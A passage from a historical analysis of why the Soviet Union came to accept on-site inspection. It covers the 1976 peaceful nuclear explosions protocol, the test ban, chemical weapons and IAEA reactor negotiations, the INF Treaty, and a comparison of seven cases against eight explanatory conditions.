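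At least 150 days before engineers began lowering the charges, the Americans had to hand over one complete set of equipment with its design information, which Soviet experts could study for up to two months. At least 35 days before the lowering began, the Americans had to deliver two more sets in sealed containers to a Soviet port of entry. The Soviets chose one for use and could keep the other until 30 days after the explosion. They added their own seals to the chosen set and took it to the site.

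Letting the host choose which set to keep discouraged spying with either one. If the Americans had hidden an extra sensor in both sets, Soviet experts could have found it in the one they kept. If the Americans had hidden it in only one, there was an even chance that the Soviets would keep that one.

Each set of the observers' equipment had two recorders, and both ran during the explosion. Afterwards each government received a copy of all the data. The two sides then chose at random, by an agreed method such as a coin toss, which recorder the observers would take home under seal. The host could examine the other for up to 30 days before returning it. Both sides therefore had the same data, and neither could change its copy undetected.

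The observers travelled through agreed ports and had the same immunities as diplomats, which covered their papers, baggage and living quarters. The protocol did not let the host reject anyone the other side named. The host could have its own staff accompany the observers everywhere, and it alone controlled the explosion. It provided transport and a telephone or radio link to the observers' government, which paid for their travel and upkeep.

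The observers' results could not be made public without the host's consent, a restriction that had not applied to the State Department's 1964 report on its Antarctic visits. The observers' government could make a statement after the explosion, but it could not reveal information that belonged to the host.

The same rules would have applied abroad. Neither government could have carried out a peaceful explosion in another country unless that country agreed to admit observers and give them the same protections.

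### Three explosions under the rules

The size of the observer team depended on the number of charges and the team's task. The table shows how the rules would have applied to three plans, assuming a separate hole for each charge.

| | One charge of 120 kilotons | Five charges of 60 | Ten charges of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total yield | 120 kilotons | 300 kilotons | 900 kilotons |
| First notice before lowering charges | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days |
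| Observers | Only if both sides agree | Host must admit them | Host must admit them |
| Largest team for checking rock | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Largest team around the time of the explosion | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Cable measurement | No | Every charge | Every charge |
| Local seismometer network | No | No | Up to 15 stations |
| Stay after the site is safe to re-enter | 2 days | 5 days | 8 days |

The single 120-kiloton charge would have required a full set of data, and Washington would have had to persuade Moscow that a visit was necessary before sending observers. Observers could then have made one visit to check the rock and another starting five days before the engineers began lowering the charge. The protocol set a minimum depth that rose with the yield, so the engineers would have had to place this charge at least 123 metres down.

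For the five charges of 60 kilotons, the observers would have had the right to arrive 20 days before the engineers began lowering charges, and to measure each charge by cable. The host would also have had to keep the charges from spoiling one another's measurements. Each had to be at least 39 metres from every other charge's cable, and the firing intervals had to be short. With 100 metres between a charge and its neighbour's cable, for example, the two charges had to go off within about ten milliseconds of each other. Otherwise the wave from the first might reach the second cable before the second measurement was complete.

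For the ten charges of 90 kilotons, the observers could have brought everything the protocol provided for, including seismometers to check for an eleventh charge. Up to 20 people could have been present around the time of the explosion. None of the charges exceeded the limit, and the total was well below the 1,500 kilotons allowed for a group.

The protocol's first article allowed a group of more than 500 kilotons to include no more than five charges of 50 kilotons or less. A plan for twelve charges of 45 kilotons would therefore have been illegal, although each charge is less than a third of the limit and the total is only 540 kilotons. Eleven such charges would have been legal, because they total 495 kilotons. The limit of five applies only to charges of 50 kilotons or less, though the sentence is easy to misread as a ban on more than five charges of any size. That reading would make the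 rule pointless, because five charges of 50 kilotons total only 250.

The protocol does not explain this rule. One likely reason is that a hidden charge would be harder to pick out among many small ones. The cable method is also less reliable for small charges, because the canister distorts the wave more.

### Why no observer ever went

No American visited a Soviet peaceful explosion under this protocol, because it never entered into force. The Senate was not satisfied with the verification, and the two governments negotiated a new protocol, which they signed on 1 June 1990. The treaty entered into force with the new protocol on 11 December 1990. According to Timerbaev, the last Soviet peaceful explosion had taken place in 1988.

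Until then, the two governments had promised to respect the 150-kiloton limit. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* notes that both also had to refrain from acts that would defeat the purpose of the treaties, because neither had announced that it would not ratify. This obligation helped keep the limit in place, but it did not give Americans a right to visit a Soviet gas field.

Ratification in 1976 might not have brought many visits either. Nordyke (1997), in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, counts 128 Soviet charges in 122 explosions, slightly fewer than the Russian figures, and puts the great majority of the charges between 2 and 20 kilotons. A single 20-kiloton charge would have required only the basic notice and the later report, and even five fired together would not have brought observers. The Pechora-Kama canal, with its long rows of charges,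 might have brought observers regularly, but Soviet engineers never went beyond the 1971 trial.

The 1990 negotiators set the threshold much lower. Under the new protocol, printed in the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, each government had to announce every year whether it planned any peaceful explosion above 35 kilotons. The protocol also banned group explosions above 150 kilotons unless the two sides first agreed on special procedures for checking them.

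## From partial offers to general acceptance, 1977 to 1990

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified the treaty on peaceful explosions when Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and wrote to Brezhnev about banning all nuclear tests. Over the next eight years Moscow made concessions on inspection in three negotiations, on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and civil reactors. Only the talks on reactors had produced a signed agreement by 11 March 1985, when Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

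### An inspection the host could refuse

Brezhnev answered within ten days that he was ready to cooperate, and Britain soon joined the talks. *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a thesis based on declassified papers from the Carter presidency, quotes an estimate that the three governments had agreed on 90 to 95 per cent of the text by the end of 1977.

The three delegations settled the problem of peaceful explosions early. In February 1977 Leon Sloss, the acting head of the American arms control agency, had warned that an exception for them would give Moscow "a substantial unilateral military asset", because Soviet engineers could go on exploding nuclear devices after American tests had stopped. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the delegations agreed to suspend peaceful explosions until they had worked out a procedure for them. Moscow, which had accepted observers in 1976 in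 order to continue its programme, was now prepared to interrupt it to get a test ban.

A Soviet draft treaty of 1975 had made no provision for inspection. It relied on each side's own instruments, an exchange of seismic data and complaints to the Security Council. In the new talks Moscow accepted inspection by request. A government that suspected a nuclear test in another country could ask to visit the site, but would have to give its grounds and supply the relevant data. The other government could refuse, but would have to give reasons.

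Khrushchev had offered a quota of two or three inspections a year. Under the new procedure a government could request an inspection whenever it had grounds, but it had no right to enter. Supporters of such a rule could argue that a refusal would be a warning, because a government that had tested secretly would have to either let inspectors find the evidence or explain to everyone why they could not come. But an innocent government might also refuse, for instance to protect a secret base, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

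The three governments also planned a separate agreement among themselves on inspections. It would list the inspectors' rights and functions and describe the host's role, much as the 1976 protocol did for peaceful nuclear explosions.

### Ten stations each

Even with inspection by request, Washington doubted that it could detect small tests. It could verify a complete ban only above certain yields, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*. The limit was very low at the known Soviet test sites, but it depended on how hard Moscow tried to hide a test. The working group thought that Soviet leaders, unsure exactly what the Americans could detect, would probably not risk cheating without an urgent military reason.

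The Americans therefore asked for seismic stations inside the Soviet Union. *CTB Negotiations*, a British government draft, describes each station's main parts as a seismometer in contact with firm rock in a deep, narrow borehole, and equipment to record its data or transmit them continuously. Washington proposed ten stations in the Soviet Union and ten in the United States, with foreign staff helping to install and service them.

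Moscow replied that the measures already agreed were enough, but that it would consider the proposal favourably if Britain also accepted ten stations, including some in the overseas territories where it had tested nuclear weapons. Britain and the United States offered one station, in England. Kokeyev and Androsov remark that it is hard to imagine anyone setting off a nuclear explosion there. Ten British stations might not have detected much either, but Moscow was arguing for reciprocity among all three parties.

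In March 1980, almost three years into the negotiations, American officials had still not decided who would pay for the British stations. According to the State Department, one option was to ask Congress for money if Britain would put three stations in its dependent territories in the Southern Hemisphere. Officials were also still discussing whether to transfer the station equipment to the Soviet Union.

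Carter had a larger problem at home, where the Energy Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the country could not be sure its warheads would work without tests, and that the planned verification would not prevent Soviet cheating. In May 1978 Carter gave up on a permanent ban and told his negotiators to seek one of five years at most. He also decided to first get the Senate's consent to a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers. Leonard concludes that these changes prevented an agreement in 1978, because the Soviets had to reconsider terms they had thought settled.

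Kokeyev and Androsov also put most of the blame on Washington, though they admit that their own government's reluctance to be more open contributed to the deadlock. Moscow had moved much further than in 1963 and might have moved further still, but because the American demands kept changing, nobody can know what it would have signed.

On 30 July 1980 the three governments reported their progress to the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, saying that the verification measures would "break significant new ground". According to the United Nations, the committee received the report too late in its session to examine it fully, and some delegations were disappointed with its substance. The Americans broke off the talks in November. Two years later Moscow presented the main provisions of a test ban to the General Assembly and again included inspection, but it had not committed itself to any of these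 measures in a treaty.

### Chemical weapons: inspectors at the destruction sites

Moscow's position on chemical weapons had been stricter still. In 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a convention requiring each government to ensure that nobody on its territory produced such weapons. They rejected international inspection because it would involve foreign personnel. They also argued that it would not work, since making poisons for war hardly differs from making chemicals for peaceful use. In 1973 they accepted that some international procedures might supplement national ones, but they still refused inspections.

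In June 1982 the Soviet Union presented a new outline of a chemical weapons convention to the General Assembly. If one government suspected another of breaking the convention, it could ask for an inspection, but the other would be free to refuse, as under the draft test ban. But inspectors would visit regularly to check the destruction of weapon stocks and the production of the small amounts of highly toxic chemicals that the convention would still allow. In February 1984 the Soviet delegation said that it could accept the permanent presence of inspectors at a plant while weapons were being destroyed there.

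This fitted the old doctrine that inspection should follow disarmament, and the American objection of 1961 still applied. Until 1987 Moscow did not offer to declare where it kept its chemical weapons, so inspectors could not have told how much of the stock remained.

### Civil reactors on a Soviet list

Also in 1982, Moscow offered to open some of its civil nuclear plants to the IAEA. Britain, the United States and France had already made such arrangements, called voluntary offers because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them of states with nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats had scoffed at the British and American offers in the 1960s. The Soviet Union signed its own agreement on 21 February 1985, eighteen days before Gorbachev took office, and it entered into force on 10 June.

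The preamble to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985) calls the offer "an act of good will" covering several power stations and research reactors. Its stated purpose was to encourage more countries to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards, and to help the Agency develop its methods. The offer was not presented as proof that the Soviet Union was making no plutonium for weapons, and such production was legal.

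Under the rules, Moscow drew up a list of plants and could add or remove plants as it saw fit. The Agency then chose which plants to inspect, but only from that list. In those plants, inspectors would use the same procedures as in countries without nuclear weapons.

Moscow could also take nuclear material out of an inspected plant. It only had to notify the Agency, and safeguards on the material then ended. Suppose inspectors had counted 160 fuel assemblies at a reactor, and the Soviet government announced that it was withdrawing ten. If the inspectors found 145 at the next visit instead of 150, they would have detected an unannounced removal, which was their task under the agreement. But they had no right to ask what had become of the ten that Moscow had announced.

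| | State without nuclear weapons | Soviet Union under the 1985 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | All material in peaceful use | Material in plants that the Agency picked from a Soviet list |
| Taking material out for weapons | A breach of the treaty | Allowed after notice |
| Rejecting an inspector | Allowed, but the Agency's board can act on repeated refusals | The same |
| Ending the arrangement | By leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same, or at six months' notice if either side decided it no longer served its purpose |

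If a design was especially sensitive, inspectors could study the documents on Soviet premises without taking copies away. The agreement also asked the Agency to limit its spending to what was necessary. This was sensible, because inspecting reactors in a country that already had thousands of warheads left inspectors less time for countries that might be trying to build their first.

The timing helped Moscow. Agency sources said in August 1985 that inspectors would visit two civil plants that month, as governments gathered in Geneva to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to open N-plants*. These would be the Agency's first inspections in the Soviet Union. The American State Department called the agreement "an important step" but pointed out that Moscow had chosen the plants and that they were among its least sensitive, according to the Los Angeles Times'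 *Soviets OK Nuclear Plant Checks; U.S. Cautiously Welcomes Offer*.

By February 1987 inspectors had access to several Soviet plants. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that Hans Blix, the Agency's director general, announced that month that Moscow would add two more, a fast breeder reactor at Beloyarsk and a spent fuel store at Novovoronezh. These interested inspectors more than ordinary power reactors because spent fuel contains plutonium and a breeder can make more plutonium than it uses.

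The agreement was binding, and it brought inspectors to facilities on Soviet soil. The treaty on peaceful explosions would have done the same, but after nine years it was still not in force. But the inspectors were international officials, and the Soviet Union could bar them from plants of its choosing at any time.

### Inspection without a right of refusal

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced a programme for eliminating nuclear weapons and said that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection and any other verification measures the parties might agree on. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, although the United States continued testing. During the moratorium, the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, ran a joint seismic experiment at Semipalatinsk,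 the main Soviet test site. The experiment brought American scientists and seismometers to a place that American diplomats had failed to open in 1980.

The first agreement between governments came in September 1986 in Stockholm, where 35 countries adopted rules for military exercises in Europe. An army planning a large exercise had to announce it 42 days in advance, and other countries could send four officers to inspect it. Harahan stresses in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history, that there was "no right of refusal". But limits on the number of inspections kept them rare. Only five took place in 1987, the first year, and American officers carried out one of them.

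On 8 December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 missiles. From 1 July 1988 American teams of ten had 60 days to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites in Western Europe and the United States. In 1961 Khrushchev had told McCloy that inspectors would not be allowed near Soviet missiles, which Americans were now counting at their bases.

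Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviets had assembled their SS-20 missiles, and the Soviets went to a rocket motor factory at Magna, Utah. For up to 13 years, they could watch the gates around the clock and patrol the perimeter. The treaty permitted more than 340 inspections in its first full year, and Washington had to create a new agency for the work, with an estimated 400 people and an annual budget of over $120 million.

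In November 1987 the governments also returned to the two treaties of the 1970s and began negotiating better verification so that they could ratify both. The Soviets preferred to measure yields with seismometers and the Americans with cables, so they agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country. The first was the Nevada test of August 1988, whose disputed yield showed how much the methods could differ. The second took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

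By September 1989 the delegations had agreed to include both methods in the threshold treaty's new protocol, along with on-site inspection. Each side guaranteed the other the chance to measure at least two tests a year by cable for the first five years, and one a year after that. Both treaties entered into force with their new protocols in December 1990.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also provided for inspections, but these stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

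### Did the earlier exceptions prepare the change?

Kokeyev and Androsov call the change after 1985 a revolution and attribute it to a new generation of politicians. They worked for the foreign ministry under those politicians and had reason to make the break look sharp. But they also describe the access rules of 1976 as "forerunners of on-site inspection", and this is easy to confirm for nuclear explosions. Soviet negotiators had accepted the cable method in 1975, and American engineers used a later version of it at Semipalatinsk in 1988. When the two sides resumed talks on peaceful explosions, the Soviet delegation wanted to revise the existing protocol instead of writing a new one, and thought this could be done before the joint experiment.

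It is harder to show that this preparation saved much time. Between March 1985 and December 1987, the INF negotiators worked out rules for inspecting more than 160 sites, with no earlier missile treaty to copy. The nuclear testing negotiators started with two signed treaties and a long protocol, and took from November 1987 until June 1990. The comparison is a little unfair, since the testing negotiators waited for the results of the joint experiment and Washington was in no hurry to restrict testing. Still, a detailed text from the 1970s did not lead to an agreement faster than a political decision by the leaders did.

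On missiles, Soviet policy before Gorbachev had been moving in the opposite direction. A missile on a test flight sends radio signals, called telemetry, that report its performance and can be intercepted by the other side. According to SIPRI, the Soviet Union began encrypting these signals in the mid-1970s, after its spies discovered how much American satellites could pick up, and encrypted more of them from 1977 onward. In January 1984 Reagan accused Moscow of breaking an agreement on telemetry encryption. Although none of the earlier cases in which Moscow accepted inspection had prepared for it, Gorbachev agreed at the Washington summit of December 1987 that a future treaty on long-range weapons should ban such encryption and give each side full access to the other's telemetry.

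The concessions of 1977 to 1985 show that Soviet officials could move towards inspection without a reforming leader. The offer of reactors survived two changes of leadership between 1982 and 1985. But in each of the three negotiations Moscow kept control over what inspectors could see. It could refuse a visit to a suspected test site, take a reactor off the list, or keep inspectors away from chemical weapons it had not yet started to destroy. Gorbachev's government gave up the right of refusal for military exercises within eighteen months of taking office, and for missile sites fifteen months later. These changes are difficult to explain as another small step in the same direction.

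The exceptions had also given Soviet officials little practice in hosting inspectors. Kokeyev and Androsov calculate that if the two sides had compromised on 11 or 12 inspections a year in the early 1960s, inspectors would have made more than 300 visits by the late 1980s, and everyone would have learned a great deal from them. Instead, American observers had visited Soviet stations in Antarctica a few times, and IAEA inspectors had only just begun work at Soviet reactors.

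By 1977, more Soviet officials had experience of negotiating about inspection. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* lists Aleksandr Zakharenkov, the deputy minister in charge of the nuclear weapons complex, and General Aleksandr Osin of the Defence Ministry in the Soviet delegation at the 1974 talks, along with Morokhov and Timerbaev. Men who built and commanded nuclear weapons had spent weeks discussing what foreigners might learn about those weapons. This probably made the later technical talks easier, though it did not lead their ministries to propose opening anything to inspection.

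Some of the most useful American experience came from the military liaison missions in Germany, which had no arms control purpose. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the new inspection agency, spoke fluent Russian and had headed the American mission.

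## What made inspection acceptable: the explanations compared

In 1990 Kokeyev and Androsov wrote that, in the agreements Soviet diplomats signed in the 1960s and 1970s, governments settled on principles of inspection only when "their application in the foreseeable future was hardly probable", as on the Moon, or when inspection "did not affect directly the activities of nuclear powers", as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For long-range missiles, both sides relied only on their own satellites and other remote means.

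This verdict explains the Moon and the seabed well, but not Antarctica, where American observers were inside Soviet stations by January 1964. The two officials leave Antarctica out of the passage. They treat the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions as a unique case, and as evidence that Moscow could have accepted more inspection in the 1970s than it did.

### Seven cases and eight conditions

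The table compares seven cases on eight conditions that might explain why Moscow accepted inspection. Six are agreements that Moscow signed, including the one on Soviet civil reactors, concluded just before Gorbachev took office. The seventh is Khrushchev's 1962 offer of two or three inspections a year, which did not lead to an inspection agreement. It is included because a condition that was also present in 1962 cannot by itself explain why Moscow signed the other six.

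The entries describe what Soviet negotiators could expect at the time, not what happened later. Under "worry about others", "yes" means inspection would have checked on something Moscow feared in another country. Parity means rough equality with the United States in long-range nuclear weapons, which Kokeyev and Androsov date to the turn of the 1970s.

| Case | Little of military value to see | Away from Soviet soil | Tight limits on visits | Reciprocity | Visits unlikely | A gain Moscow wanted | Worry about others | Nuclear parity |
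|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test-ban offer, 1962–63 (failed) | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| The Moon, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Safeguards on other states, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The seabed, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
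| Peaceful explosions, 1976 | Partly | No | Yes | On paper | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soviet civil reactors, 1985 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### Low stakes

Five of the six agreements concerned places where visitors would see little of military value. The agreement on peaceful nuclear explosions fits this pattern only in part, because the observers would have stood near nuclear charges they could not examine.

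The 1962 offer does not fit this explanation. Small earthquakes are common in Soviet Central Asia, so inspectors would probably have gone there often, and SIPRI describes the region as one of the most sensitive military areas in the country. Khrushchev had wanted to confine visits to earthquake regions, so he may have thought that two or three visits a year were worth the exposure.

The exposure also depended on what inspectors would do when they arrived. One plan, published in the record of a congressional hearing in March 1963, called for a team of about 20 people, including two cooks, to stay for about six weeks with several tonnes of equipment. Proof of a hidden test would have required drilling, and SIPRI calculates that even with 1980s seismology, a single hole would have had at best one chance in 250 of reaching the evidence.

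Averell Harriman, who negotiated the 1963 treaty, testified ten years later that Moscow had accepted inspection in principle but would never have agreed to the inspections his own experts wanted. His treaty provided for no inspections, so he had some motive to believe that nothing better was available, but the size of the planned inspection operation makes his judgement plausible.

Low stakes explain why Moscow did not object to inspection, but not why anyone asked for it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 obliges its parties only to consult and cooperate when problems arise. According to SIPRI, the American arms control agency defended this in 1976 by arguing that the usefulness of such weapons was "at best questionable", so a violation would not much affect the military balance. When both governments think they give up little by accepting a ban, they can just as easily leave out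 inspection. The Americans asked for inspection in Antarctica and on the Moon, and Moscow insisted on it for West Germany.

Four of the agreements kept inspectors off Soviet soil and covered places with little to see, so they cannot show which condition mattered more. The 1985 agreement separates the two, because it opened plants inside the Soviet Union that held few military secrets. Moscow's willingness to sign it suggests that the government cared more about what inspectors might learn than about whose territory they were on. Soviet diplomats still cared about territory. The first of the Soviet negotiator Issraelyan's seven principles of verification, reprinted by SIPRI, is that verification must not prejudice a state's sovereign rights.

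Tight limits on visits are a less consistent feature. *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, written when both arrangements were new, describes them as "limited in scope and applicability". The Antarctic Treaty does cover a limited area, but observers may go anywhere within it. *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* calls the visits "no-warning inspections".

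Moscow limited inspection more tightly where there was more to see. In Antarctica, where there were no weapons, it accepted a right to inspect without quotas or advance notice. It opened only those civil reactors on a list that it could change, and the 1976 protocol spelled out what observers at a nuclear explosion could and could not do. That much detail reflected an American preference, according to SIPRI, but the pattern still matches another of Issraelyan's principles, that the extent of verification should be proportionate to the obligations it checks. The principles set only upper limits, however, and SIPRI could not find a Soviet text explaining how much inspection would be enough.

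Kokeyev and Androsov's condition, that nobody expected to use the right to inspect soon, clearly fits only the Moon and the seabed. Safeguards inspectors were bound to visit East European reactors, and they went to Soviet ones within six months of the 1985 agreement. Moscow could also expect visits in Antarctica, since American officials had promoted the treaty partly as a chance to practise inspection.

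### What Moscow stood to gain

Moscow wanted something from every agreement. In 1959 it wanted a place in the settlement of Antarctica, in 1968 a check on West Germany, in 1976 permission to continue its peaceful nuclear explosions, and in 1985 more members for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It got less of what it wanted from the other two agreements, giving up its demand for tracking stations to get the Outer Space Treaty and its plan for a demilitarised seabed to get the Seabed Treaty.

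But Khrushchev had something to gain in 1962 too, and a complete ban on nuclear tests was arguably a larger gain than any of the others. Moscow probably would not have considered inspection without something to gain, but that was not enough to bring the two sides to agreement.

Moscow's worry about other countries distinguishes the cases better. It feared an American nuclear test in Antarctica and a West German bomb, and inspection offered some protection against both. It stopped treating inspection as a concession in the West German case and demanded more of it than Washington did. It also began the seabed talks by proposing to open every installation to inspection, when the Americans had microphones on the ocean floor and more to lose from visits.

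In 1962 Soviet leaders did not think they needed inspectors in the United States. Kokeyev and Androsov repeat the argument made at the time that remote instruments could already detect and identify every nuclear explosion. Seismometers in many countries had recorded Gnome, an American underground explosion in December 1961. Early in 1962 the Americans detected an underground Soviet test that Moscow had not announced.

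Neither example settles the question, because recording a test is easier than proving that a small tremor was not an earthquake. But if Soviet leaders believed the argument, they had nothing to gain from inspections in the United States, and inspectors at home were only a drawback.

Reciprocity does little to explain why Moscow accepted inspection. The failed offer was reciprocal, while the safeguards of 1968 did not apply to the Soviet Union. In 1985 Moscow opened its reactors to an international agency and received no right to inspect anyone in return, though Britain, France and the United States had made similar offers earlier. In 1976 it accepted inspection rights that were equal on paper, knowing that the Americans had no peaceful explosions planned.

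Soviet negotiators appealed to reciprocity mostly when they were reluctant, for example when they asked for ten seismic stations on British territory in the late 1970s. Moscow could evidently do without reciprocity when it wanted an agreement, though its appeals may still have been sincere.

### Parity

Kokeyev and Androsov complain that parity should have made Moscow accept inspection, and they call its continued caution "an anachronism". On this reading, parity removed a good reason to refuse inspection but did not give Moscow a reason to accept it.

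Moscow accepted inspection in Antarctica, on the Moon and in other countries' nuclear plants before it reached parity. But both agreements that would bring inspectors onto Soviet soil came later, as did its offer to let inspectors watch the destruction of chemical weapons.

The most useful comparison is between two Soviet decisions about civil reactors. In the 1960s, when Washington and London offered to open some of their civil plants to the IAEA, Moscow scoffed and refused to do the same. In 1982 it offered to open some of its own on similar terms, including the same freedom to choose the plants. Inspectors would have learned little about weapons on either occasion. Only the circumstances had changed, including the arrival of parity with the United States.

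It was not the only one, however. By 1982 IAEA inspectors had been working in Eastern Europe for a decade, and France had made an offer. Soviet attitudes to military secrecy had also loosened in some areas. Late in the talks on SALT II, the second treaty limiting long-range weapons, the Soviet delegation handed over official figures for its own launchers and bombers. According to SIPRI, the delegation's head, Vladimir Semyonov, told his American counterpart that this had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history". But over the same years Soviet engineers were encrypting more of the signals from their missile tests, so parity did not bring openness everywhere.

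The missile treaties of the 1970s, which did not provide for on-site inspection, are weak evidence of how Moscow would have answered a determined demand for it. According to the Arms Control Association, President Johnson told Brezhnev that the United States was ready to place "maximum reliance" on national technical means, and for about ten years the talks then went ahead without on-site inspection.

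The Arms Control Association contrasts this with treaties among many states, where inspection won acceptance fairly quickly. Moscow may have found it easier to admit foreigners under a rule that applied to everyone, but the treaties in question, on Antarctica, outer space and non-proliferation, all applied outside the Soviet Union, so the number of parties may have mattered little.

### Canals or low stakes?

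The 1976 treaty is the hardest case to explain, because it would have put Americans beside nuclear charges inside the Soviet Union. Moscow's wish to dig canals explains much of its acceptance. Brezhnev made his invitation to protect the programme, and under the final terms Moscow had to admit observers only for large groups of charges, such as the canal would have needed.

If Moscow had given up large group explosions, it could have continued its work on gas fields and storage caverns without having to admit anyone. It accepted observers to keep the option of excavating on a large scale.

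The main difference between this bargain and Khrushchev's failed one was who chose the place to be inspected. In 1963 the Americans wanted to pick a suspicious tremor and search hundreds of square kilometres around it, whereas under the 1976 protocol Soviet engineers would pick the site and announce it half a year in advance. Neither the canal nor the number of foreigners explains why the later bargain succeeded. The protocol allowed up to 20 observers at the largest explosions, about as many as the American inspection team of 1963, and they too could have stayed for several weeks.

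This gave the Soviets time to remove anything they did not want the Americans to see, and the protocol barred inspectors from examining the design of the charges. The information the host did have to disclose about the explosion would have been little help in planning an attack on the Soviet Union.

Inspection carried low stakes in Antarctica because of the location. For peaceful nuclear explosions, negotiators had to lower the stakes by agreeing on rules, which took about eighteen months. Moscow was willing to spend that time because it wanted the canal, and the rules made the treaty safe for it to sign.

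Soviet negotiators made the same distinction in SALT I, the first round of missile talks. When the Americans suggested inspections on request, the Soviets replied that they had no trouble with inspection by invitation, but that refusing a request would have political consequences.

Under all six agreements, Moscow could know beforehand roughly what visitors would see, which would not have been true of the 1962 offer on American terms. No other condition in the table separates the agreements from the failed offer as clearly. Knowing in advance was not enough by itself, though, because Moscow refused to open its civil reactors in the 1960s even though it would have known what inspectors would find there.

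Moscow may also have wanted the threshold treaty more than the canal. Washington would not ratify that treaty, which limited weapon tests, without an agreement on peaceful explosions, and the Soviet expert Georgy Arbatov had thought his country's leaders might lose interest in peaceful explosions.

Soviet diplomacy had also made unmonitored explosions hard to defend. According to Quester, Moscow refused to endorse the treaty for a nuclear-free Latin America partly because it allowed peaceful nuclear explosives, which Soviet officials called indistinguishable from bombs. Having made this argument to Brazil, Moscow could hardly expect Washington to accept Soviet explosions without monitoring.

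### Self-interest and propaganda

Some Western commentators, whose view Quester describes as "cold-warrior skepticism" about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, saw nothing remarkable in Moscow's position. They thought Moscow had everything to gain and nothing to lose, because it had never meant to give nuclear weapons to Hungary or Czechoslovakia, and the treaty would keep West Germany from getting them. The same argument covers inspection, since the inspectors would visit plants in other countries.

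Quester replies that sponsoring the treaty did hurt Moscow politically. Egypt, India and Cuba disliked the treaty, and even the Japanese Communist Party opposed it. As a sponsor, the Soviet Union drew some of the resentment that would otherwise have fallen on Washington and London alone. It could have behaved like France, which hoped that nuclear weapons would not spread but let others take the blame for preventing it.

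Critics of the seabed treaty thought the superpowers had looked after each other's interests. *The Seabed Arms Control Issue 1967-1971* (Barry, 1972), a history of the talks, is subtitled "A Superpower Symbiosis". Only the two superpowers had the equipment to check what lay on the ocean floor. SIPRI quotes the complaint that a poorer country with a suspicion would need the help of "one superpower in opposition to the other superpower". The criticism is fair but incomplete, because the two governments disagreed for most of 1969 about how much to ban and who could inspect, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want a treaty at all.

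Self-interest alone doesn't explain why Moscow accepted inspection, because it fits every outcome. Moscow was also pursuing its interests when it refused seven inspections a year in 1963. A useful explanation has to identify which interest changed and when, as the fear of a growing West German nuclear industry does for the mid-1960s.

Propaganda is a more specific charge. Governments, including both superpowers, often made proposals they knew the other side would refuse, a practice one historian called "onus-shifting". Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to SALT I, recalled that Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept.

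Quester suspects that Soviet enthusiasm for inspecting West Germany was partly of this kind. But Moscow kept pressing for the treaty after a more accommodating government took office in Bonn in 1966. In July 1968 it persuaded nearly all the Arab governments that received its aid to sign, though the treaty was unpopular in their capitals. Shortly after invading Czechoslovakia that August, when it might have preferred to keep quiet, it lobbied at a conference of non-nuclear states against resolutions that could have damaged the treaty.

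Quester also sees a practical reason for denying Euratom an exemption from IAEA inspection, because Japan would have asked for the same.

The commitments were not worthless, even if Moscow made them out of self-interest or for propaganda. A 2026 white paper from Kobe University calls Antarctic inspection a "significant breakthrough" because Moscow was resisting inspection of national facilities throughout this period. That seems too strong for a continent without weapons, where each side mainly wanted to be sure the other had none. But a government interested only in propaganda could have praised open access in speeches while keeping its stations closed.

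### How far seven cases can go

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only seven cases, so no statistical method could show which condition mattered most. Comparing the cases can still rule out some simple claims, such as that Moscow accepted inspection only where nobody would use it, or only where it was reciprocal.

Some entries are also open to dispute. A reader who thinks the canal was never a serious project would change "partly" to "yes" under "visits unlikely" for 1976, but would then have to explain why Soviet negotiators fought so hard over large groups of charges.

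The list of cases is also biased, because it consists almost entirely of agreements. Moscow refused many more inspections than it accepted, and some refusals may have met several of the same conditions. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, tried to avoid this problem by studying failures as well as successes. He compared Eisenhower's Open Skies plan, which failed at once, with the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which held for almost three years and then collapsed, and with the agreement on nuclear weapons in NATO that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

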